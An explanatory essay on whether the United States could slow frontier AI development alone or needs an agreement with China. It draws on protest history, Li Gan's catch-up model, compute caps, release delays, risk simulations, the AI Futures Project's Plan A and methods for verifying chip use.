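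Chinese consumers can choose between AI products, and they do complain about them. Donoghue describes large social media campaigns against facial recognition and against the algorithms that manage delivery riders. But a boycott would probably cost Chinese laboratories less than it would cost OpenAI. Chinese laboratories give many of their models away, so people in China or the West who refuse to use those models don't reduce the laboratories' revenue. The industry also has heavy state backing.

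### Blocking data centres

Local opposition has hurt American AI companies more than boycotts have. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, found that opponents blocked $18 billion worth of American data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion worth. Opponents object at planning hearings, file lawsuits and refuse to sell their land. The government can force a sale, but this is so unpopular that developers rarely ask for it.

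Some campaigners now want to go beyond individual sites. The organiser of a protest in Denver in October 2026 demanded a statewide moratorium, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. Frontier training needs so much compute that enough refusals would eventually slow it. But a developer turned down by one county can try another, and most residents object to noise, water use or electricity bills, which a company can sometimes fix without training a smaller model.

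Nobody in China has comparable power to block a data centre. The state owns urban land, and homeowners hold only the right to use it for a fixed time. Villages own rural land collectively, and ChinaTalk reports that village heads often make deals without meaningful consent from the people who live there. Environmental review is also weaker. A student who did fieldwork in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, found residents indifferent to them. Residents told her the buildings had almost no impact on "ordinary people like us", since outsiders got the technical jobs.

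If American opponents won widely, they would restrict American compute but not Chinese compute. This would be one of the stronger kinds of unilateral restraint, imposed without anyone negotiating anything in return.

### Pressing elected governments

On 20 October 2026 activists held walkouts in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The organiser, Irreplaceable, is a new non-profit that wants Congress to regulate AI. Its founders include climate activists and union leaders. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners with far more members than the San Francisco turnout suggests, including the union National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen.

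State politicians have moved faster than Congress, but they have less power. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders can verify. The signatories say AI is likely to develop faster than governments can act. Their request covers competition between companies, but an American state cannot make a treaty with China.

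Chinese citizens have no national election in which to vote the Party out. They can petition officials, sue or complain online, but the authorities decide which complaints to answer. Li writes that petitioners often face imprisonment and abuse.

Voters can do something that strikers and boycotters cannot, though. They can press a government to negotiate with Beijing.

### The indirect route to Beijing

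Many campaigners never expected to influence China directly. They want Western governments to seek an agreement, or Western companies to promise to stop if others do.

The hunger strikes of September 2025 show the difference between conditional and unconditional demands. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month and demanded that the company stop developing more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's office in London, Trazzi for about a week and Sheremet for about two. They wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other leading companies did. Because the promise was conditional, DeepMind would have risked little by making it. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

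A year later Trazzi helped organise a march of dozens of people past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. The marchers wanted a global treaty to limit advanced AI, and a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). They also urged the companies' employees to quit.

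Many protesters want a deal that includes China, which is a fair reply to the China objection, but not all of them do. Reichstadter set no condition about rivals, the October walkouts aimed at an American freeze, and the Denver organiser wanted a moratorium in Colorado. The objection applies in full to those demands, unless a government uses them as part of a bargain.

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of 28 July 2026, took the indirect route more deliberately than any other campaign. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck. The signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI-run research deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted the option to do so later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had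 spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that they turned to Washington because they were, in effect, in a prisoner's dilemma.

The letter had 1,224 signatures soon after publication and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes an estimate, based on an early count and staff numbers on LinkedIn, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. That is a weak base for a strike, especially as signing a letter is much easier than striking. But the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the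 letter. A petition signed by the boss is closer to industry lobbying than to a labour dispute, which may make it more persuasive in Washington.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger of extinction. thezvi defended the vague wording because it let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same request.

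Two months after the letter, the White House announced its dialogue with China on AI, which is still far short of an agreement to slow down. The signatories may have helped bring about the dialogue, but the two governments had already discussed guardrails at their summit in May.

### What the missile protests of the 1980s achieved

There is a good historical test of the indirect route. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO responded by deciding to station new American missiles in Western Europe and offering to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons.

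In the protests that followed, about 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and around a million gathered in New York in June 1982, many of them to demand that both superpowers freeze their arsenals. Millions more marched in Western Europe in the autumn of 1983. The protests did not stop the missiles. West Germany's parliament approved deployment on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks the next day.

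Yet on 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each sent inspectors to watch the other. Reagan had proposed something close to this in November 1981, but Moscow rejected his "zero option", under which the United States would not deploy its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones they were meant to counter.

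Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that public pressure pushed Western governments into negotiations and helped produce the zero option, and that Gorbachev took ideas from peace activists and anti-nuclear scientists. Jeffrey Herf takes nearly the opposite view in *War by Other Means* (1991). He argues that the Soviet leaders hoped Western protesters would stop the American missiles, so they had no reason to give up their own. In his account, they made concessions only after West Germany had resisted the protests and the American missiles had arrived.

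Both explanations could be partly right. Protest helps explain why Reagan made the offer, and deployment helps explain why Moscow would gain by accepting it. Neither fully explains why the Soviet Union refused in 1981 and agreed in 1987. In a 1991 article on the treaty, the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen attributed much of that shift to the change in Soviet thinking under Gorbachev. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and Western protesters had no say in his selection.

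An AI agreement doesn't require a free protest movement in China. Soviet police harassed and imprisoned members of the small independent peace group that formed in Moscow in 1982, but the Soviet government still signed the treaty. Because China lacks independent unions and elections, though, nearly all the public pressure will fall on Western governments.

Herf's warning also applies. If Beijing expects Western campaigners to win a halt that requires nothing of China, it has little reason to offer anything in return. Protesters who want Chinese restraint would do better to demand a pause that depends on it, as the New York marchers did when they called for a freeze by both sides. They would also need many more people than the crowd outside OpenAI in October 2026, which was small enough to fit on one bus.

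### Public anxiety about AI inside China

Beijing also faces public anxiety about AI at home. The Tencent Research Institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users in September 2025, and nearly 80 per cent worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. Younger people were more anxious about their jobs than older ones. In another survey, reported by the People's Daily, about 72 per cent of young respondents were concerned about good jobs and the impact of AI, their second-biggest worry after the cost of housing and living.

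ChinaTalk, which collected these findings, says the young are so worried because AI threatens office jobs first. Chinese households spend 17 per cent of their income on education in the hope that their children will get those jobs. Most other workers have less to fear for now. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that 72 per cent of Chinese workers must be physically present to do their jobs, compared with 47 per cent of Americans.

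The Chinese state tends to respond to public anger once it has spread. In 2020 a report on how algorithms put delivery riders in danger went viral. Ten months later eight government departments issued guidelines requiring platforms to consult unions or workers' representatives about algorithms that affect workers' rights. When drivers protested against robotaxis, the state news agency Xinhua at first compared critics of automation to machine-breakers, but official outlets later began to treat the critics' worries as a legitimate problem.

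Courts have since given workers some protection. In Hangzhou, a financial technology company told an employee that AI could do his quality-checking work, tried to move him to a job that paid 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and fired him when he refused. In April 2026 the court ordered the company to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, ruling that an employer's ability to replace a worker with cheaper AI is not by itself a lawful reason for dismissal. The authorities made it a "representative case", which they publicise to show other courts and employers what they want. They can also remove rulings from public view, and in early 2021 officials took more than 11 million out of the national database in three months.

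Officials have acted on other complaints too. Shanghai regulators intervened after chatbots on a companion app produced sexual content harmful to minors, and in 2026 the government restricted children's use of such services. But it has been less willing to redistribute the gains from AI. Xi Jinping has condemned "welfarism", which he says makes people lazy. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has supported a tax on the output of robots. Opponents of the tax, such as Cai Lei, a former vice-president of the retailer JD.com, argue that competition for technological leadership must come first.

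These complaints are mostly about how companies use AI. The Hangzhou ruling makes it harder to replace a clerk with a model, but it does not stop anyone from training better models. Many Chinese people also see DeepSeek's success as a national achievement, which makes it harder to win support for slowing down. According to Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy, people who are anxious about AI mostly respond by learning to use the tools before their colleagues do.

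## The case that the leader can slow down alone

Neither Western protesters nor anxious Chinese office workers have given Beijing much reason to hold its laboratories back. But if Chinese developers get much of their speed from following the Americans, an American slowdown might slow them too, even if nobody in China chose to slow down. The second premise of Bessent's argument, that Chinese developers can keep advancing alone, would then be false.

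mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter post about the employees' letter of July 2026, pointed out that two popular beliefs fit together badly. Many people think that China will overtake America if America slows down. Some of them also think that Chinese companies make progress by copying American models. But if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing the American models might be enough to slow AI everywhere, with no treaty. The author called this speculation and admitted that the evidence was mostly "a few interesting tweets".

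In December, ChinaTalk made a fuller case that America could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, perhaps without an agreement with China. It reached this conclusion by considering together how the United States might pace its AI and how much distillation has helped China. It credits the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought with working out the first, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, with estimating the second. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that worries about AI risk, similarly argues that China is keeping up but could not do so without American help.

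### The limit Amodei sets

Amodei's September essay contains the best-known plan for slowing down before China agrees to. First, outside evaluators would get employee-level access to each company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democracies would coordinate with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in that order, so he would welcome an early deal with Beijing, but his plan does not require the democracies to wait for one.

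In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the democracies slow down by more than their lead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". In the essay, he asks policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on chip smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists restrictions on chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models. In his November essay, Amodei again wanted Washington to keep its export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, while seeking Beijing's cooperation on safety.

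Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down by at most the number of months they are ahead. That is correct if Chinese laboratories progress at the same speed whatever the Americans do. But if distillation helps those laboratories enough to be worth stopping, they would presumably progress more slowly without newer American models to distil. The democracies could then slow down by more than their lead without falling behind.

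Aiming for a lead "as large as possible" also sets no date to start slowing down. People in Washington told Qian that they would be more comfortable with pacing once stricter controls had put America further ahead. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. One way to get further ahead is to let American AI speed up its own development, which is what Amodei wants to restrain.

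### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) worked out how much longer than its lead a leader could stop before the follower caught up. He distinguishes the raw lead, which is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today.

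In Gan's model the follower has two sources of speed. Its own research carries it forward by a fixed amount *a* each month, whether or not anyone is ahead. Drafting closes a fixed share *d* of the gap *G* each month. A wide gap therefore gives the follower a lot to copy, and a narrow one gives it very little, much as a teacher who knows only slightly more than the pupil has little left to teach. Altogether:

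follower's speed = *a* + *dG*

Now the leader halts. The gap shrinks at the follower's speed, and the follower loses speed as the gap shrinks. The easiest way to find the catch-up time is to add *a*/*d* to the gap. The sum shrinks at the constant rate *d*, as a radioactive substance decays. It starts at *G* + *a*/*d*, and the follower draws level when only *a*/*d* is left. This takes

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*, where *u* = *dG*/*a*

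Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the ratio of the speed the follower gets from drafting to the speed it gets from its own research on the day of the halt.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both sides were moving at *a* + *dG*, and the raw lead was *G*/(*a* + *dG*) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

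The ratio depends only on *u*. As *u* approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1, so against a follower that copies nothing, a halted leader stays ahead for exactly as long as its raw lead. With a lead of seven months, roughly what Epoch AI finds on average, the formula gives these results:

| *u* | Share of the follower's speed that comes from drafting | Catch-up time for a 7-month lead | Follower's speed as it draws level, compared with before |
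|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 7 months | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 9.7 months | 50% |
| 3.9 | 80% | 14 months | 20% |

So a follower that gets four-fifths of its speed from drafting needs twice as long to catch up as one that gets none, but most of the extra time comes while closing the second half of the gap. With *u* at 3.9, the follower closes the first half in about four and a half months and the second in another nine and a half. Without drafting, it would close each half in three and a half months. The follower's dependence therefore gives a government seven more months if it only wants to avoid being overtaken, but just one more if it insists on keeping at least half its lead.

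David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. In this model, he is nearly right about the start of a halt. The leader loses about 95 per cent of a month's progress in the first month, but that loss falls to about a quarter of a month's progress by the thirteenth.

### Slowing down without stopping

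Few people propose a complete halt, and Amodei rejects one. Suppose instead that the leader continues at a lower, steady speed *v*. Each month the leader adds *v* to the gap *G*, while the follower removes *a* through its own research and *dG* through drafting. The gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/*d*, where the two effects balance.

If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research (*v* ≥ *a*), the gap never closes. If the leader moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader finishes the race first. The leader therefore only has to match the pace the follower could manage by itself, which may be much slower than the follower's current pace.

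A leader can slow down and stay ahead, but still use up much of the time it might need later. In the earlier example, the leader is seven months ahead and drafting supplies 80 per cent of the follower's speed. If the leader halves its pace, it stays ahead indefinitely, because the follower's own research runs at only about a fifth of the leader's former pace. But the gap shrinks from seven months of progress at the old pace to about 2.6. If the leader later had to stop altogether in an emergency, the follower would catch up in about 8 months, compared with 14 before the slowdown.

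If the follower gets only half of its speed from drafting behind the leader, the leader can slow to half pace, but no further, without being caught. At half pace, its lead keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. If the follower does not draft at all, the leader will eventually lose its lead after any lasting slowdown.

### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

Gan calculated how much China depends on drafting from assumed figures rather than measuring it. His main example has a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. He took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which had judged the lead to be 4 to 8 months and the catch-up time to be about 12. In Gan's full model, where both sides' computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, these figures imply that drafting accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial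 progress.

Citing the 81 per cent as evidence for the 12 months would therefore be circular. If the AI Futures Project had chosen nine months, Gan's simple formula would give a drafting share of 58 per cent. Gan also assumes his other main inputs, which are that compute doubles every six months and that a laboratory needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast.

The raw American lead comes closest to being measured, but estimates of it still differ. Epoch AI puts it at seven months. ChinaTalk adds two months because Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American laboratories often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

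ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not draft at all. This estimate measures something different from the 14 months in the table, so it doesn't confirm that figure. If the estimate is right, China would reach today's American frontier in 13 or 14 months on its own, and sooner with whatever it could still learn from the halted American models. Two rough estimates, made in different ways, thus put the catch-up time at about a year. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants America to slow down alone, but neither estimate is solid enough to base national policy on.

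The mtslive author wanted somebody to measure what share of each non-American model derives from the public abilities of American ones. Such a measurement would be much closer to *u* than a guess about catch-up time. Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, had made a rough estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the author did not know how confident Leech himself was in it.

### Limits on compute and on AI-run research

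A cap on compute slows the leader and so narrows the gap. ChinaTalk expects such limits to take away a good part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in ability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one. A laboratory can therefore lose a large share of its compute but a much smaller share of its progress.

According to Institute for Progress figures reported by ChinaTalk, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which alone should be worth a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If the Americans gave up half their compute, they would lose a little over three months of lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose six and a half months, nearly all of a seven-month lead. This rough calculation suggests that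 they could keep a useful lead under a moderate cap on compute but not under a severe one.

A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had used the same kind of reasoning. It estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years, and concluded that safety rules would affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". But that post was about safety regulation, which is a much smaller burden than halving the industry's compute.

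Gan's calibration allows a much larger slowdown. A leader that normally spends half its compute on research could cut that share to 0.86 per cent and never lose the lead. At the same level of ability, the follower's research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Because speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader can match that pace with less than 2 per cent of its usual research compute. The 0.86 per cent figure should not be relied on, because it depends on the assumed catch-up time and a small error could lose the lead. If the leader cut the share to 0.5 per cent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

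Limits on AI-run research affect the gap differently, because how much they slow a laboratory depends on how fast AI is already improving itself. Amodei's compulsory wait between one model and the next, for example, would last up to 90 days. If a laboratory would otherwise produce a new model every six months, adding the full wait would stretch that to nine. If AI had cut the work to two months, the same wait would stretch it to five. The rule would therefore slow progress much more during an intelligence explosion than it would now. People worried about loss of control most want a brake during an explosion, but that is also when an unrestrained rival close behind is most dangerous to a country.

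### Release delays

Delaying releases gives the follower less to copy without slowing the leader. Musk suggested something like this in September. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

ChinaTalk illustrates the effect with a hypothetical case in which distillation and other ways of following closely are worth about six months of progress to China. If American laboratories hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two sides may hardly change. The real gap, counting unreleased models, might even grow.

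America's lead would appear to shrink, at least at first. For six months the best publicly available model would stay the same while Chinese models got closer to it, even as the American laboratories' unreleased models kept improving. Anyone who follows the leaderboards would conclude that China was catching up. Qian describes how readily people in Washington already believe this, although evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind. A policy that protects the lead could therefore easily lose political support because it would seem to be wasting that lead.

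Delaying a model's release should protect against distillation better than hiding its reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI already do. When customers use a model for programming, they can still see the files it edits and the tests it runs, and a Chinese laboratory can train on those. If no customer can use the model, a laboratory cannot collect its reasoning or its actions this way. This protection weakens if companies give selected customers early access, because a grey market in China already resells access to Claude through foreign proxies and sometimes sells the conversations as training data.

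Delaying a release does not stop a spy from copying an unreleased model, or a researcher from describing a promising technique in a blog post or at a party. It also does not slow the more dangerous work inside the laboratories. ChinaTalk therefore suggests that governments could combine a release delay with a cap on compute. The cap would slow that work but give up some of the lead, and the delay would win some of it back.

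### Buying more time

Amodei's measures against China would give the leader more time by slowing the follower. In Gan's terms, chip controls mostly reduce *a*, the follower's own research, and measures against distillation and theft reduce *d*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes a recent example of each: a rule in force since 19 November that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and American laboratories' defences against distillation.

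Gan calculated what such measures would add to his 12-month catch-up time, starting from the same six-month lag:

- Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months.
- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months.
- Halving the rate at which the follower drafts lengthens it to 14.9 months.

Halving the drafting rate would take a remarkable improvement in security and would still add less than three months. Halving it well before the slowdown would help more, because the gap would have time to widen. Anthropic has said that acting now on chips and distillation might make it possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, and its hope would require doubling or trebling a lead that has stayed at around seven months.

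Beijing can also retaliate. NDTV points out that it could restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If Chinese leaders responded by spending much more on chips and research, *a* would rise, and the controls would shorten the time they were meant to extend.

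### Slowdowns that make things worse

Slowing down is meant to make a catastrophe less likely, and an unrestrained follower can cause one as well as the leader can, so it is not enough for the leader to stay ahead. Gan tried to include both dangers in a simulation of the period between AI that can do machine learning engineering by itself and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the direction of the results matters more than their size.

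The follower races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table shows the chance that either side causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the danger ends for everyone when the first side finishes. In the last column, the other side continues until it finishes too.

| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first finisher | Both sides run to the end |
|---|---|---|
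| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does research only with models several months old | 87% | 97% |

The two 12-month pauses have very different results. A pause helps mainly by giving researchers time to learn how to make later models safer, so a company that uses the time to serve more customers wastes most of it. Amodei also insists on this point, and believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. But Gan's example leaves room for only one year. Two years would require a much larger lead or China's agreement.

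The last two rows weaken the case for the United States regulating alone. Without a foreign rival, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and making researchers use older models lowers it to 68. With a rival racing behind, both rules raise the total risk. They slow the leader near the end, when its AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, with equally dangerous systems and less knowledge of how to control them. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

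Doing research with older models resembles Amodei's compulsory wait, but only loosely, because the effect depends on the length of the wait and Gan was not simulating Amodei's bill. Still, in Gan's simulation, a leader that slows down alone does better if it does so early, so anyone drafting such a law should check how it would work in the last few months before very powerful AI, with China close behind.

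The last column shows the more serious problem. Most of the benefit of a unilateral pause disappears if the follower keeps going after the leader has finished. The 29 per cent figure depends on the leader being able to end the danger from China's AI once its own is complete, for example through what Gan calls "a defensive intervention". He acknowledges that the model assumes this and does not establish it. That is a large assumption for a policy whose attraction is that it does not need Beijing's consent. If China's own programme can still go wrong after America has safely finished, slowing down alone mainly protects people from American mistakes.

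### Rivals that the leader cannot see

The leader can slow down safely only if it knows how large its lead is. This is fairly easy to judge at present, because most of the main Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download and test. It would be much harder if Beijing moved its strongest work into a secret programme, which no agreement would prevent if the slowdown were unilateral. The United States might then keep slowing down for months after it had lost its lead.

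The United States also has followers other than China. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimated to NPR that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He has an interest in making the gap sound small, but if he is roughly right, an American slowdown has to account for the closest laboratory that its rules don't cover, whichever country it is in.

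A slower frontier would also give China more time to use the AI it already has. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's strategy is to accept a lag of a year or two in models and win on applications, by putting less capable AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner and on a larger scale. A country with this strategy loses little when the frontier slows. The gap that Gan's model tracks would not reflect any of this.

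### The bill for the companies

A developer that holds back a trained model for six extra months earns nothing from it in that time, though it has already paid for the training. ChinaTalk accepts that American laboratories would lose money under either kind of restraint, but doubts that their lost revenue would all go to Chinese competitors. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which supports that doubt. But NDTV reports that Chinese models cost customers much less and threaten to take market share from the same two companies. Customers who could no longer get a better American model would have less reason to pay American prices.

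Smaller Western companies object for a different reason. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a slowdown agreed privately among the large laboratories would "lock in the advantage" of the companies with the most compute and money. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

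Whether this would happen depends on whom the rule covers. If only the leaders had to slow down, smaller companies could catch up for the same reasons China could. If everyone had to stop, each company would keep its current position, which Bellamy objects to. A rule that covers only models above a certain level of ability would let smaller companies catch up before they had to stop alongside the leaders. That would be fairer to them, but the leaders would lose the commercial advantage that Amodei hopes a coordinated slowdown would preserve.

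Competition law is a further obstacle. The four consumers who are suing large laboratories over an alleged deal to slow down complain that their AI subscriptions are improving more slowly. The companies can't easily answer this by pointing to safety, because a slowdown is meant to slow improvement. According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks that laws will take too long and that companies should meanwhile set voluntary standards together. But each further agreement about how fast to go would give the plaintiffs more evidence.

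A statute would largely solve this, since companies that slow down because the law requires it are not conspiring. In November Amodei outlined a bill with speed limits on AI that builds AI. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes in the newsletter post *AI* (2026). To pass such a bill, they would still need the signature of President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

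## The case for stopping together

An American halt can last only as long as China needs to catch up, which is 12 months in Gan's main example. If both sides stop, neither loses ground to the other, and the pause can last longer.

Gan simulated how much a joint pause might reduce the risk of catastrophe. If both sides pause for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can continue after a lone leader would have had to restart. The chance falls to 7 per cent with a two-year joint pause and to 2.3 per cent with a three-year one. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once one side has safely finished. If the slower side then finishes its own programme with its usual, weaker safety work, the chance of catastrophe with a two-year joint pause is still 79 per cent, so both sides have to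 use the time to make their systems safer.

The most detailed plans for a halt all include China. Susan Rice's freeze would be negotiated with China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research, but let people keep using today's safe applications. The most detailed of these plans is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A.

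### Plan A, step by step

Plan A is a story about the years up to 2040, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not as a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if Washington and Beijing had not acted. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how it would work:

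1. **The agreement.** In 2029 the American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. The project finds this plausible because China shares many American worries and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.
2. **New chips.** Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China, can make them. The two governments order them to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors to watch.
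3. **Existing chips.** Each side declares what it has. Most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent.
4. **Audited data centres.** The chips go to licensed "whitesites", which the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies may train frontier models only there.
5. **A rising ceiling.** From the early 2030s companies train stronger models up to a limit that both countries raise at the same time. People everywhere can use the results.
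6. **The pause.** In 2035 both countries stop at about the level of the best human experts. They keep the models inside guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment.
7. **The restart.** Development resumes in 2040. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause can continue.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo, in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), said that this should cover everything in the research clusters, while customers' conversations would stay private. Outside researchers could then spot dangerous methods, and each government could more easily see what the other's companies were doing. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the appeal in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". But people working on a secret project could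 read the same publications.

Kokotajlo also worries that if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before, because both countries would have gone on building data centres. He therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new chips. Each could hold a kill switch for its rival's data centres, or the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Governments may find this the hardest part to accept, since each would be letting its companies spend fortunes on machines that its rival could destroy.

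The AI Futures Project does not want the slowdown to last indefinitely, because agreements between rivals tend to break down eventually. A project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors had missed might produce an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model also needs fewer machines, which makes cheating easier to hide. The plan is therefore to go as fast as safety allows. In the story, the economy roughly doubles each year at that pace, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs.

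The project estimates that something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### What inspectors would look for

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. They could start locating chips almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple method in which inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location, which would require fewer visits but more trust in the chips' security.

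It is harder to find out what a chip is doing, because companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to tell the difference. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing through. The operator would first hand over a hash of its records, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the records, for example by repeating the computation. They would do this on machines with no outside connection, so the company's secrets would not have to leave the building.

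A secret advance could give itself away in several places:

- Inspectors count fewer chips in a data centre than its owner declared.
- A factory has made more chips than its licensed customers received.
- An undeclared site uses as much electricity as a large data centre.
- A cluster that is supposed to serve customers is doing the computations of a training run.
- An employee reports it.

Governments can look for some of these signs without the other side's permission. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor foreign compute. It also recommends research programmes, hardware for testing and building a fully verifiable data centre, so a lot of the equipment is still unproven. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology would take one or two years to get ready. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less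 than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

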